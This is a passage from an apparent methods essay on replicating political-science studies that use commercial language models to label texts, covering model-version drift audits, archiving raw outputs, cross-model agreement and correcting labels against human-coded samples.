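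The journal's replication team then runs the package. According to Political Analysis' *Making data available for replication*, the team may be unable to complete the check when a study relies on a proprietary API, in which case replicating a subset of the results may be enough. Each article carries a short note on the outcome. In one standard wording, the team replicated only portions of the analysis "due to reliance on third-party APIs", and the journal gives the cost and instability of those APIs as possible reasons. Readers can tell from this wording that the team left out the parts that depended on calls to the model.

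Cost is a weak reason to skip the labelling in a study of ordinary size. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran 19 language models on 7,977 items from 18 labelling tasks, and the closed models cost between $0.12 and $7.90 per 1,000 items. At the highest price, relabelling all 2,000 carbon-tax posts would cost about $16, and a sample of 200 would cost less than $2. A journal could run such a sample during review, while the snapshot still exists. Some labels would differ by chance, but Political Analysis already has wording for results that match "to within approximation error".

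### Archiving the raw answers

A model's answer can contain more than a label. Suppose the model answers "Against, unless this is meant ironically" for one post and declines to answer for another. A script that stores a 1 for any answer beginning with "against" and a 0 for everything else loses the qualification in the first answer and stores the refusal as a 0. If the researcher has saved the complete answers, a replicator can count refusals or apply a different rule years after the model has been withdrawn. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* gives a parallel from immigration research, where scholars can deposit scans of historical documents alongside the dataset they made from them.

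A useful archive has one row for every call, with the post's identifier, the prompt, the settings, the time, the complete answer and the label taken from it. It also needs both the model name the script requested and the one the API returned, because these can differ when the script uses an alias. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) add a manifest, a single file that lists the provider, version, settings and prompts, and keep the raw answers and final labels in separate folders.

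Ibrahim and Zaki come close to this standard. For every call to the main commercial model in their study, they logged the model version and the company that served it, and they released their records call by call. But they did not record the time of each call, which would have taken only one more column. Without those times, if the model had silently changed halfway through, nobody could tell from the archive which labels came before the change.

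### A drift audit

An archive documents a change of version but doesn't tell the researcher whether the change matters. For that, Camuffo and colleagues, who study business strategy at Bocconi University, propose a drift audit:

1. Before the main labelling begins, draw an audit set, by default 100 texts. About 60 should be clear cases, 30 should lie near the boundary between categories and 10 should be unusual. If money allows, have two people code each text and settle their disagreements, which gives gold labels.
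2. Freeze the set, so that nobody adds, removes or corrects a text. Publish its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the contents.
3. Label the set with the starting version. Record kappa against the gold labels and the share of texts in each category.
4. Label the same set again, with the same prompt, whenever the provider, model, version or settings change. In a long study, also do so at regular intervals, such as every quarter, which can catch silent changes.
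5. Compare the results. If kappa has moved by less than 0.05 in either direction, continue. Otherwise pause, and either find the cause or return to the old version.
6. Log the date, the reason for the audit, both kappas and the decision, and publish the log with the study.

Researchers should set the thresholds in advance. In a more detailed version of the rule, Camuffo and colleagues treat a change of 0.05 to 0.10 as a warning and a larger change as a failure.

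In an example of the procedure with invented numbers, the audit set has 100 carbon-tax posts, of which 20 are hostile by the gold labels. The old version produces the results in the earlier accuracy table, and the researcher tests two possible replacements.

| | Old version | Replacement X | Replacement Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts labelled "against" (of 20) | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Other posts labelled "against" (of 80) | 6 | 11 | 15 |
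| Share labelled "against" | 18% | 26% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Kappa | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Change in kappa | – | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Decision by kappa | – | Continue | Pause |

Replacement Y fails the test, as it should. Replacement X passes, although it labels nearly 50% more posts as hostile than the old version does. It finds more of the hostile posts but also wrongly labels more of the other posts as hostile, and the two effects cancel out in kappa. Suppose the researcher codes the posts from 2025 with the old version and those from 2026 with X, and the labels shift as much in the whole collection as in the audit set. She will report that hostility rose by eight percentage points, even if it did not change. Camuffo and colleagues say that the distribution of labels should also stay similar between runs, but their numerical thresholds apply to agreement and calibration.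 An audit also needs a limit on how much the label shares can change, with a separate limit for each party if the study compares parties.

The 0.05 rule is also very sensitive to single posts. If the old version missed two more of the hostile posts, its kappa would fall from 0.55 to 0.46 and the study would pause. Random sampling in the model's output could cause that without a version change, so it makes sense to label the audit set several times at the start to see how much kappa varies. Camuffo and colleagues consider 30 to 50 texts sufficient for simple categories, but in a set of 50 with the same proportions, one more miss would trigger a pause. An audit set of 100 can signal possible drift but is too small to measure it precisely. Estimating the change in kappa across the whole collection to within 0.05 would take roughly 1,600 posts with gold labels, if the versions differed on a tenth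 of the posts.

After an alarm, the researcher can finish the project on the old snapshot if it will remain available long enough. Otherwise, she can relabel every post with the new version so that all the labels come from the same model. The worst choice is to keep the old labels for the early posts and label the later posts with the new version.

### Public monitoring of political answers

A drift audit protects the study that runs it. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Metaxa and Engler (2026) propose a standing public record instead. Researchers would ask many models the same political questions every day or week and save the answers. Their own system, AI Watchman, already sends weekly queries on hundreds of topics. The main argument for starting early is that researchers can't find out later how a model would have answered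 a question nobody asked it at the time.

Because the same prompt can produce different answers on the same day, Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. Covering 300 topics on five models with 20 repeats would take 30,000 calls a week, or about 1.6 million a year. Even then, a refusal rate of 50 per cent on one topic would have a margin of error of about 22 points, so a single week's figures would show only large changes. Pooling topics or weeks would make smaller changes detectable.

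Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and they want foundations and universities to share the infrastructure. They also call for a new programme at the US National Science Foundation. They want legal protection for researchers because some social media companies have taken legal action to discourage similar work.

The proposal would help questionnaire studies most. Once a model is retired, a public archive would provide a second record of its answers besides the author's own, collected by people with no stake in the finding. The archive would cover only the questions that the monitors had asked. It would not contain the labels for any study's carbon-tax posts, although the monitors could add a few public audit sets to their weekly queries.

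### When the records outlast the model

When the audit gives a bad result, the remedy is to return to the old version, which works only while the company still offers it. In a sample log, Camuffo and colleagues show a project that switches from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4 and goes back after kappa falls from 0.68 to 0.52. OpenAI is scheduled to withdraw the last GPT-4o snapshots in January 2027. After that, a team in the same position could still document the drop in kappa but could no longer return to GPT-4o.

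Once a model version is no longer available, human coders can still check its saved labels, but nobody can test a reworded prompt or use the same version to label next year's posts for the series. Saved questionnaire answers can support the claim that the version favoured higher taxes in March 2026, but researchers can't find out whether it would have done so if the question had mentioned the deficit.

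No one can fully verify the records. A hash can show that the file has not changed since its deposit, but not that the named model wrote the answers or that the author reported every version she tried. Feuerriegel and colleagues recognise that researchers could manipulate their results through careful prompting and tuning, and suggest that preregistration, which means publicly filing a plan before the work begins, may be needed. A plan that named the snapshot and the prompt would make selective reporting harder to hide.

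An archived open-weight model would avoid most of the losses, but researchers could still leave runs unreported. The case for a closed model with full records is therefore strongest when that model labels the texts clearly better than any open one. Cheng and colleagues did not find this on any of their nine tasks. If a researcher has also run an open-weight backup on the same posts, others can use the backup to extend the series after the closed model is retired.

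## The case for judging replication by distributions and by agreement across models

A replicator who sends the same posts to the same model may get slightly different labels back even if nobody has made a mistake. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera argue that a single run is one draw from a model's distribution of possible answers, so a replication succeeds when it recovers a similar distribution of results, even if the output isn't identical. They also want a finding to hold when other reasonable models do the labelling, which would make the retirement of any one snapshot matter less.

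### Repeated runs and crowds of coders

When political scientists replicate crowd-coding, they already require only that the new crowd produce similar averages, because the same workers never return. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose treating labels from several models as the work of several coders, whose agreement a researcher can measure.

They find another precedent in how researchers test trained classifiers. A researcher divides her hand-coded texts into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until she has tested on every part. Doing this for ten different random divisions gives 100 scores. RoBERTa, an open model that researchers train to classify texts, can score an F1 of 0.81 on one part and 0.90 on another. The mean and spread of the 100 scores describe the classifier better than any single score.

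A crowd of workers is more like several models than like several runs of one model. Running one model thirty times is like asking one worker to code the same posts thirty times. Her answers may be very consistent, but they don't show how a different worker would have coded the posts. Repeated runs therefore help assess replicability, while comparing models helps assess robustness.

### The two-deviation band

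For replicability, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest setting margins in advance. A replication might have to score within two standard deviations of the original mean, for example. They report three F1 scores for Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, on a political advertising task: 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The band follows in three steps:

- The mean is (0.5128 + 0.5124 + 0.5144) / 3 = 0.5132.
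- The scores differ from the mean by −0.0004, −0.0008 and +0.0012. The squares of these differences add up to 0.00000224. Dividing by 2 (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.0011.
- Two standard deviations are about 0.0021, so the band runs from 0.5111 to 0.5153.

A new run of Gemma 4 that scored 0.514 would count as a successful replication, and one that scored 0.505 would not. A successor that scored 0.60 would also fall outside the band, although it labels the advertisements better. So would one that scored 0.52, which is more than six standard deviations above the mean. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera intend the criterion for reruns of the same model version, so the band is of little help after that version is retired, when a replicator may have only a successor to test.

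Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.0006 to 0.0067, so the correct band could be anywhere from half to six times as wide as the calculated one. By chance alone, about 23 per cent of single reruns of an unchanged model would fall outside a band based on three runs, compared with about 6 per cent for a band based on thirty. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera advise researchers to choose the number of runs according to the uncertainty they observe.

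### Different labels behind the same score

An F1 score counts mistakes without recording which texts they concern. Take the 100 carbon-tax posts again, 50 from each party, with 10 hostile posts on each side. Two runs each find 12 of the 20 hostile posts and wrongly mark 6 others, so both have an F1 of 0.63:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Party A: hostile posts found (of 10) | 10 | 2 |
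| Party B: hostile posts found (of 10) | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms in each party's posts | 3 | 3 |
| Party A: share labelled "against" | 26% | 10% |
| Party B: share labelled "against" | 10% | 26% |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

If the false alarms fall on different posts each time, 28 of the 100 labels change between the two runs. The estimated gap between the parties goes from 16 points in one direction to 16 in the other, but a test based on F1 would count the second run as a perfect replication.

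The example is extreme, but Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recognise the problem. They ask for similar margins for the number of texts that change label and for the regression coefficients, and they advise researchers to examine the distribution of coefficients directly. These additional margins matter most to anyone who cares about the finding. A paper that reports only a mean F1 and its standard deviation has not met the standard.

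### Where the models make their mistakes

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compare different models by looking at which texts each one gets wrong, which they call error-structure analysis. They measure the overlap between two models' mistakes with the Jaccard index, which is the number of texts both models mislabel divided by the number at least one mislabels. Suppose two models each mislabel 14 of the 100 posts, so both have an accuracy of 0.86. If they share 10 of those mistakes, the overlap is 10 / 18, or 0.56. If they share only 2, about what chance would produce, the overlap is 2 / 26, or 0.08.

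Combining models helps less when their errors overlap. If three models are each right 86 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 95 per cent of the time. If they all misclassify the same posts, the vote is right 86 per cent of the time, no better than a single model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore advise researchers to use the best single model when the errors coincide and to try combining models when they differ. In both cases, researchers should test the combination against the best model on hand-coded texts before adopting it.

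Their own tests show that the models' errors overlap a good deal. On tweets by members of the US Congress, which coders had marked as civil or uncivil, the five best set-ups of text-generating models had an average overlap of 0.52, compared with 0.13 for unrelated errors. On articles coded for whether they conveyed a political threat, the average was 0.63, compared with 0.12. RoBERTa, which had learned the categories from hand-coded examples, made more distinctive mistakes, and its overlap with the text-generating models was 0.24 on the tweets and 0.27 on the articles.

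All five text-generating set-ups mislabelled the same 298 tweets, about a tenth of the collection, and RoBERTa labelled 182 of those correctly. A majority vote would still have mislabelled those 182, because the five set-ups would have outvoted RoBERTa. A researcher without gold labels would not have known when to trust RoBERTa over the others.

A researcher can give more weight to the votes of models that score better, or remove a model that does far worse than the rest. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would remove only clear outliers, because a model with a poor overall score may be the best on one category. They also use stacking, in which they fit a logistic regression on a hand-coded sample to predict the gold label from several models' labels. The regression gives a probability for each text, which they then use in design-based supervised learning, a method of correcting estimates with human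 labels.

### Averaged estimates of party positions

The best-developed political application of the approach is *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025). Kenneth Benoit and Michael Laver, who had earlier helped develop crowd-coding, and their co-authors used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to place parties on six issues, based on 235 election manifestos in 21 languages.

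Three models each wrote a short English summary of what a manifesto said on an issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, or returned "NA" if a summary gave no clear position, for a total of nine scores. A second round, with three worked examples in the prompt, brought the total to 18. The average of these scores was the party's estimated position.

Benoit and colleagues compared these averages with surveys in which country specialists had placed the same parties. Because experts disagree with one another, the researchers also split the expert panels at random and correlated the two halves to get a realistic upper limit for the models' correlation with the experts. They ran the models in August and September 2024 and again in December, and later repeated the work with three open-weight models. All the figures below are correlations.

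| Issue | Experts with experts | Models with experts, first run | Models with experts, second run | First run with second | Open-weight with commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Social policy | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Immigration | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| European Union | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
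| Environment | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Decentralisation | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

On four of the six issues, the models came about as close to the experts as could be expected. Averaging helped most where single scores were noisy. On the environment, scores from a single pairing of summariser and scorer correlated with the experts at 0.66 on average, while the mean of all 18 scores correlated at about 0.75. On social policy, averaging raised the correlation by only about 0.01.

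The December run is also a small test of version drift. Benoit and colleagues describe it as reproducing their results with the same models, but they used new snapshots that OpenAI and Anthropic had released in the meantime. Only the Gemini version stayed the same. The averages were robust on every issue except decentralisation.

However, a correlation cannot detect every kind of drift. If the new versions had placed every party one point further to the right, the correlation between the runs would still have been perfect. A study of change over time needs the average score, as well as the ranking, to stay the same across model versions.

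Models can agree with one another and still differ from experts, as they did on decentralisation. When they scored the same summaries, the average scores of any two models correlated at about 0.86, but the ensemble's correlation with the experts was below 0.5. Benoit and colleagues think the models read the manifestos correctly. Almost no manifesto opposes decentralisation, and human coding of the same documents supports this, so the experts were probably drawing on other knowledge of the parties. If so, the experts measured what parties want rather than what they publish, and a researcher who needed that measure would not get it by adding more models.

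Models might also agree because they all rely on knowledge of the parties from their training data. To test this, Benoit and colleagues removed party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. This suggests that the names had little effect on the scoring, but they could still have affected the summaries, which the models wrote from manifestos that included the names.

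### Errors that models share

A vote among models is most persuasive when the models err independently, and a good deal of evidence suggests that they do not. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

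n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, three models would be worth about 1.7 votes, and adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. For human annotators, the corresponding figure was about four to six across the three datasets. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the items and its best member on 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

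Agreement among the leading models may be weaker evidence of a correct label than the number of models suggests, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

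Models have also shared an error on political texts, which neither study covered. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that all the models tested on political stance softened strong judgements towards neutral ones. In the carbon-tax study, several models with this tendency might all label the heating-bill post "other". If one party's legislators write more bluntly than the other's, every model could understate the gap between the parties, and the researcher would report that her finding was robust. Similarly, every text-generating model that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tried on the congressional tweets gave the party difference the wrong sign.

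Voting across models helps on some tasks. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a vote of three models on election-related social media posts generally agreed better with crowd workers' labels than single models did, especially when the models came from different families. Five models did slightly worse than three. Disagreement between models can also help a researcher decide which texts to send to a human coder. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders and found that the models disagreed more on the texts that divided the humans. The labels on the remaining texts may still be wrong, because models can agree on a wrong label.

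### The target of inference

The importance of agreement across models depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, ask researchers to state their target of inference, or what they want to draw conclusions about, before they begin. In the carbon-tax study the target is the legislators, so a gap that appears only with GPT-4o labels is suspect. In a questionnaire study of GPT-4o's own stance, different answers from Claude would not invalidate the finding about GPT-4o, but they would invalidate a general claim about language models.

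Argyle and colleagues also warn that success with one task or model does not carry over to another, so they want researchers to validate every use. Prompts do not transfer reliably either, which complicates replication with a successor model. If an old prompt produces poor labels with a new model, the prompt may be at fault. Argyle and colleagues would have the researcher rule out such causes before concluding that the new model cannot do the task.

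For long projects, they suggest that researchers preregister a standard of performance instead of a particular model. The carbon-tax researcher could commit to an F1 of at least 0.75 on each party's posts and use any model that meets it. Unlike the two-deviation band, this rule would let a more accurate successor pass. It would also reveal whether a model classifies one party's posts much worse than the other's, if she had hand-coded enough posts from both.

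Argyle and colleagues do not think every paper must test every model, and for some purposes one well-validated model is enough. But validation on a few hundred posts may miss a bias that affects the coefficient, and running two or three more models is cheap. Benoit and colleagues spent about $1,100 on all their commercial-model scores and about $300 on the open-weight replication. If the coefficients differ across models, the result depends on the model. The researcher still needs human labels when they agree, to check whether the models are making the same mistake.

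## The case for correcting labels against human coding

A researcher can hand-code a random sample of her posts and compare those labels with the model's to measure how often the model mislabels posts, and in which direction. She can then adjust her downstream estimate for these errors. On this view, it hardly matters which version of the model produced the labels, because a less accurate version makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

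Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed the best-known method of this kind in 2023, and the political scientists James Bisbee and Arthur Spirling have defended a simpler one. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, explain why economists might want such a method. Statisticians can prove how ordinary regression will behave, but nobody can prove how commercial models will behave when their workings are secret and their makers keep releasing new ones. The paper's framework relies instead on a validation sample of texts with known labels.

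### How a change of version creates a false trend

Two error rates determine how far a model's labels distort a percentage. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of truly hostile posts that the model labels "against". Specificity is the share of all other posts that it correctly labels "other". Suppose 30 per cent of the carbon-tax posts are hostile in both 2025 and 2026, and the researcher labels the first year with an older version and the second with a newer one:

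| | Older version (2025) | Newer version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Hostile posts labelled "against" | 27.0% of all posts | 24.0% of all posts |
| Other posts labelled "against" | 7.0% of all posts | 2.1% of all posts |
| Total labelled "against" | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Hostility seems to have fallen by about eight points, although only the model has changed. The newer version is also slightly more accurate, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have no reason to worry. With 1,000 posts a year, the p-value for the false decline is about 0.0001, and collecting more posts would make it smaller.

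The observed share is the sum of the hostile posts that the model finds and the others that it wrongly marks:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected estimate for the older version is (0.34 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.80, or 30 per cent. For the newer version, it is (0.261 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.231 / 0.77, also 30 per cent, so the trend disappears. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible, because the model is as likely to label a hostile post "against" as any other post.

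### When one party's posts attract more errors

If the model has the same error rates for both parties' posts, the measured gap between the parties shrinks. Suppose 40 per cent of party A's posts and 20 per cent of party B's are hostile. A model with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 would label 42 and 26 per cent as hostile, so the gap falls from 20 points to 16. The true gap is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.80 here. Statisticians call this attenuation, and it makes a real difference harder to detect.

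Error rates that differ between the parties can create a false gap. Suppose 30 per cent of each party's posts oppose the tax and the model's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but party B's legislators often quote the tax's opponents to rebut them. The model mistakes some of these quotations for opposition, so its specificity is 0.95 for party A and 0.85 for party B. It labels 30.5 per cent of A's posts and 37.5 per cent of B's "against", a false gap of seven points.

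If the researcher corrects both figures with the average specificity of 0.90, she gets 25.6 and 34.4 per cent, and the false gap grows to almost nine points. She gets 30 per cent for each party only if she uses a separate specificity for each. She would also need separate rates for anything else that affects both the errors and the comparison, such as a post's length or year, and she is unlikely to think of everything.

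### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, does not require the researcher to know what the errors depend on. She chooses posts for hand-coding at random, with probabilities that she sets herself. She then replaces each of the model's labels with a corrected outcome:

corrected outcome = prediction + (sampled indicator / sampling probability) × (gold label − prediction)

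The prediction is the model's label, 1 for "against" and 0 for "other". The sampled indicator is 1 if a human has coded the post and 0 if not. Suppose the researcher hand-codes one post in five, so the sampling probability is 0.2:

- If nobody has hand-coded a post, the corrected outcome is simply the model's label.
- If the coder agrees with the model, the label also stays the same.
- If the model missed a hostile post, the corrected outcome is 0 + (1 / 0.2) × (1 − 0) = 5.
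- If the model wrongly marked a post, it is 1 + (1 / 0.2) × (0 − 1) = −4.

A value of 5 or −4 makes no sense as a label for one post, but it works in an average because each error found in the sample stands for about five in the whole collection. A hostile post that the model missed has a 20 per cent chance of entering the sample and receiving a 5, and an 80 per cent chance of keeping its 0, so on average it receives a 1, which is the gold label. Every other post also receives its gold label on average, whichever party wrote it and whatever caused the model's error. The only requirements are that the researcher knows each post's sampling probability and that none is zero.

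Suppose each of the two parties in the example has written 1,000 posts and the researcher hand-codes 200 from each. The model labels 305 of party A's posts "against", and a typical sample contains 6 missed posts and 7 false alarms, so the corrected total is 305 + 5 × (6 − 7) = 300. The model labels 375 of party B's posts "against", and a typical sample contains 6 missed posts and 21 false alarms, so the corrected total is 375 + 5 × (6 − 21) = 300. The correction removes the false gap without the researcher calculating a specificity for either party. She can also use outcomes corrected this way in a regression.

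A real sample would not match these proportions exactly, so the correction adds uncertainty. The margins below treat the 2,000 posts as a sample from a larger stream.

| Labels used | Expected gap (true gap: 0) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels for all 2,000 posts | 7.0 points | ±4.1 points |
| Gold labels for 400 posts, no model | 0 | ±9.0 points |
| Model's labels corrected with the 400 gold labels | 0 | ±6.8 points |
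| Gold labels for all 2,000 posts | 0 | ±4.0 points |

The uncorrected estimate is precise but wrong. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from hand-coding 700 posts without a model, so using the model spared the researcher from reading about 300 posts. That is useful, but far less than she might have hoped for when she had 2,000 labels for a few dollars.

The model version still matters because a better model would make fewer errors to correct and so save more work. The method can also improve on the model's raw labels because, as Fang and colleagues explain, it uses the hand-coded texts to predict the gold label from the model's label and other information, such as the party. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept that such corrections restore validity but reduce precision, and they combine several models to recover some of the lost precision.

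Early results showed that the method could work with a weak model. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2023) describes a follow-up in which Egami and colleagues used labels from FLAN-UL2, an open model from Google, to estimate how common each category was in 17 classification tasks. With only 25 gold labels, their confidence intervals contained the true value more than 86 per cent of the time on every task, including those on which the model performed worst. Researchers usually aim for 95 per cent. Intervals based on so few labels can also be very wide. Without a model, 25 gold labels would place a true share of 30 per cent only to within about 18 percentage points.

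### A more relaxed view of model versions

Bisbee and Spirling argued in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art* (March 2025) that researchers worry too much about having the best model. They counted four new versions of ChatGPT since July 2024 and thought an older or weaker one was often acceptable. In their view, misclassification is "rarely going to overturn conclusions", though a researcher needs a gold sample to check whether a study is an exception.

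Researchers may use labels as a predictor, such as a politician's party inferred from tweets, and take the outcome from other data. Errors in these labels attenuate the estimated effect, making it smaller than the true one. If the two parties are equally large and the model assigns a fifth of each party's politicians to the wrong side, the estimated difference between the parties is 60 per cent of the true one. If one party has only a quarter of the politicians, the same error rates reduce the estimate to about half of the true difference. In both cases, the estimate is too small but has the right sign. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, random error in a predictor reduced a slope of about 0.5 to 0.29.

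Bisbee and Spirling correct for this with bias-adjusted least squares, which Nguimkeu and colleagues published in 2021. The researcher estimates the two misclassification rates from the gold sample and uses them to scale the coefficient back up. In the simulations, this removed most of the bias.

Bisbee and Spirling then had 14 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, infer politicians' parties from their tweets in 11 countries. The error rates varied little between models, and the correction worked for all of them. However, they had constructed the outcome to be unrelated to the errors, which is what the correction assumes. They listed a real outcome, the share of US senators' tweets about Covid-19 in 2020, as a case in which the errors were related to it.

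Their second test used social media posts that human coders had marked as offensive or inoffensive. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo each mislabelled between 20 and 23 per cent of the posts. They missed between 34 and 42 per cent of the offensive posts and marked about 15 per cent of the inoffensive ones as offensive. In this collection, 28 per cent of posts were offensive, and these error rates imply that the models would report between 26 and 29 per cent, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. In a collection where only 10 per cent were offensive, the same rates would give 18 to 20 per cent. A version that gives the right share in one collection may therefore be far off in another.

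Bisbee and Spirling concluded that the correction might fail or inflate the estimate on these posts because the errors depended so heavily on the true label. This limits their reassuring verdict. If errors are unrelated to everything else in the regression, changing the model version mostly changes how much the coefficient shrinks. If they are related to party or to the outcome, a new version can create an effect or reverse one, and a correction based on two overall error rates cannot fix this. Design-based supervised learning can fix it, and its R package corrects both outcomes and predictors. Simulations cannot establish how often published findings suffer from this more serious kind of error.

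If a correction works, the accuracy lead of closed models also matters less. Bisbee and Spirling draw this conclusion and call accuracy-based arguments against open-source models overstated. A researcher who corrects her labels can use an open-weight model and hand-code more posts to make up for its additional errors.

### Drawing the gold sample

The gold labels must come from the study's own texts. A model's score on a public benchmark can mislead because the texts and their labels may have been in its training data. To avoid this problem, Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, tested models on 27 annotation tasks from 11 datasets that were not public. They argue that without human labels, researchers cannot test their assumptions about how well a model performs. Error rates from another study may not apply, since legislators may express hostility differently from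 the newspaper readers or activists in that study.

The sample must also be random. Camuffo and colleagues recommend an audit set with fixed numbers of clear, borderline and unusual texts. A researcher can use this set to detect drift, but she can use it to correct an estimate only if she knows how likely each text was to be included. The same limit applies to a set of posts that an assistant picked because they seemed interesting.

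A random sample can give some posts a higher chance of selection than others. If only 2 per cent of 2,000 posts are hostile, a simple random sample of 200 would contain about four hostile posts. The researcher could instead hand-code half of the posts that the model labels "against" and one in twenty of the rest. The formula remains valid, but each hostile post she finds among the rest counts as 20 and moves the estimated share by one percentage point. Two or three such posts, found by chance, could then largely determine the estimate. Fang and colleagues advise researchers who want to compare subgroups or periods to sample from each one separately.

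Gold posts that a researcher has used to improve the prompt no longer test the model fairly, because the prompt has been adapted to them. The model will make fewer errors on these posts than on the rest of the collection, so the correction will be too small. Fang and colleagues use 10 to 20 per cent of the hand-coded texts for developing prompts, 40 to 60 per cent for choosing among them, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final evaluation. Under this split, only 80 to 120 of 400 gold labels would be left for measuring errors. A researcher who wants all 400 for the correction has to hand-code several hundred more.

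### When human coders disagree

Design-based supervised learning recovers the estimate the researcher would have obtained if humans had coded every post, so it cannot remove the coders' errors. Suppose 30 per cent of each party's posts are hostile, but the coders overlook one in ten of party A's hostile posts because they do not recognise its legislators' irony, and make no mistakes with party B's. The corrected shares will be 27 per cent for party A and 30 per cent for party B, and the gap will come entirely from errors in the gold labels.

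Agreement between human coders is often poor. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students in political science applied the same codebooks to 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance, and it was below 0.4 for half of the studies. The students had no training in the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so a well-prepared team would probably do better. Rare categories also partly explain the low alphas. In four studies, the students agreed on more than 85 per cent of labels even though alpha was below 0.45.

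Experts also disagreed more on the texts that divided the language models. In two of the studies, specialists coded 20 texts each, half of them texts on which the models agreed most and half on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on the first half and 60 per cent on the second. These figures are rough because there were so few texts, but 60 per cent is close to the 50 per cent expected from choosing between two labels at random.

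Better instructions helped more. When the students received a revised codebook for one study, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2026) distinguish scoring errors, in which someone misapplies a category, from conceptualization errors, which come from an incomplete definition of it. If the carbon-tax codebook doesn't mention posts that call for delaying the tax, and the coders consistently label them "other", the corrected estimate will leave out these posts too, however accurately it reproduces the coders' work.

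Researchers disagree about whether human labels should be the standard for correcting model labels. *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) defines the truth as whatever the researcher's chosen measurement process, such as experts applying a careful set of rules, would produce with unlimited time and money. This definition gives the correction a clear target and leaves the researcher to defend the process she chose. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* rejects the presumption that the human is right whenever a human and a model disagree, because some texts support more than one reading.

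For such texts, it proposes reporting bounds. The researcher identifies the ambiguous posts, then counts them all as "other" for the lower bound and all as "against" for the upper one. If 10 of party A's 100 posts are ambiguous and 26 of the remaining 90 are hostile, between 26 and 36 per cent of A's posts are hostile. If party B's posts give the same figures, the gap between the parties could be from −10 to 10 percentage points. This range reflects the uncertainty but is not very informative, which gives the researcher another reason to improve the codebook first.

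Bisbee and Spirling suggest that a researcher could use the most advanced model available to produce the gold labels. This would be much cheaper than human coding, but the company can retire that model too, and its successor may apply a different standard. Models also often share errors, and comparing the cheaper model's labels with the advanced model's won't reveal the errors they have in common. Human labels have a similar weakness to model labels when a project lasts for years. If one team codes the 2025 posts and another codes the 2026 posts, a difference in their habits can create a false trend. The researcher can reduce this risk by having the same coders label posts from both years, mixed in random order.

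### Correcting across versions

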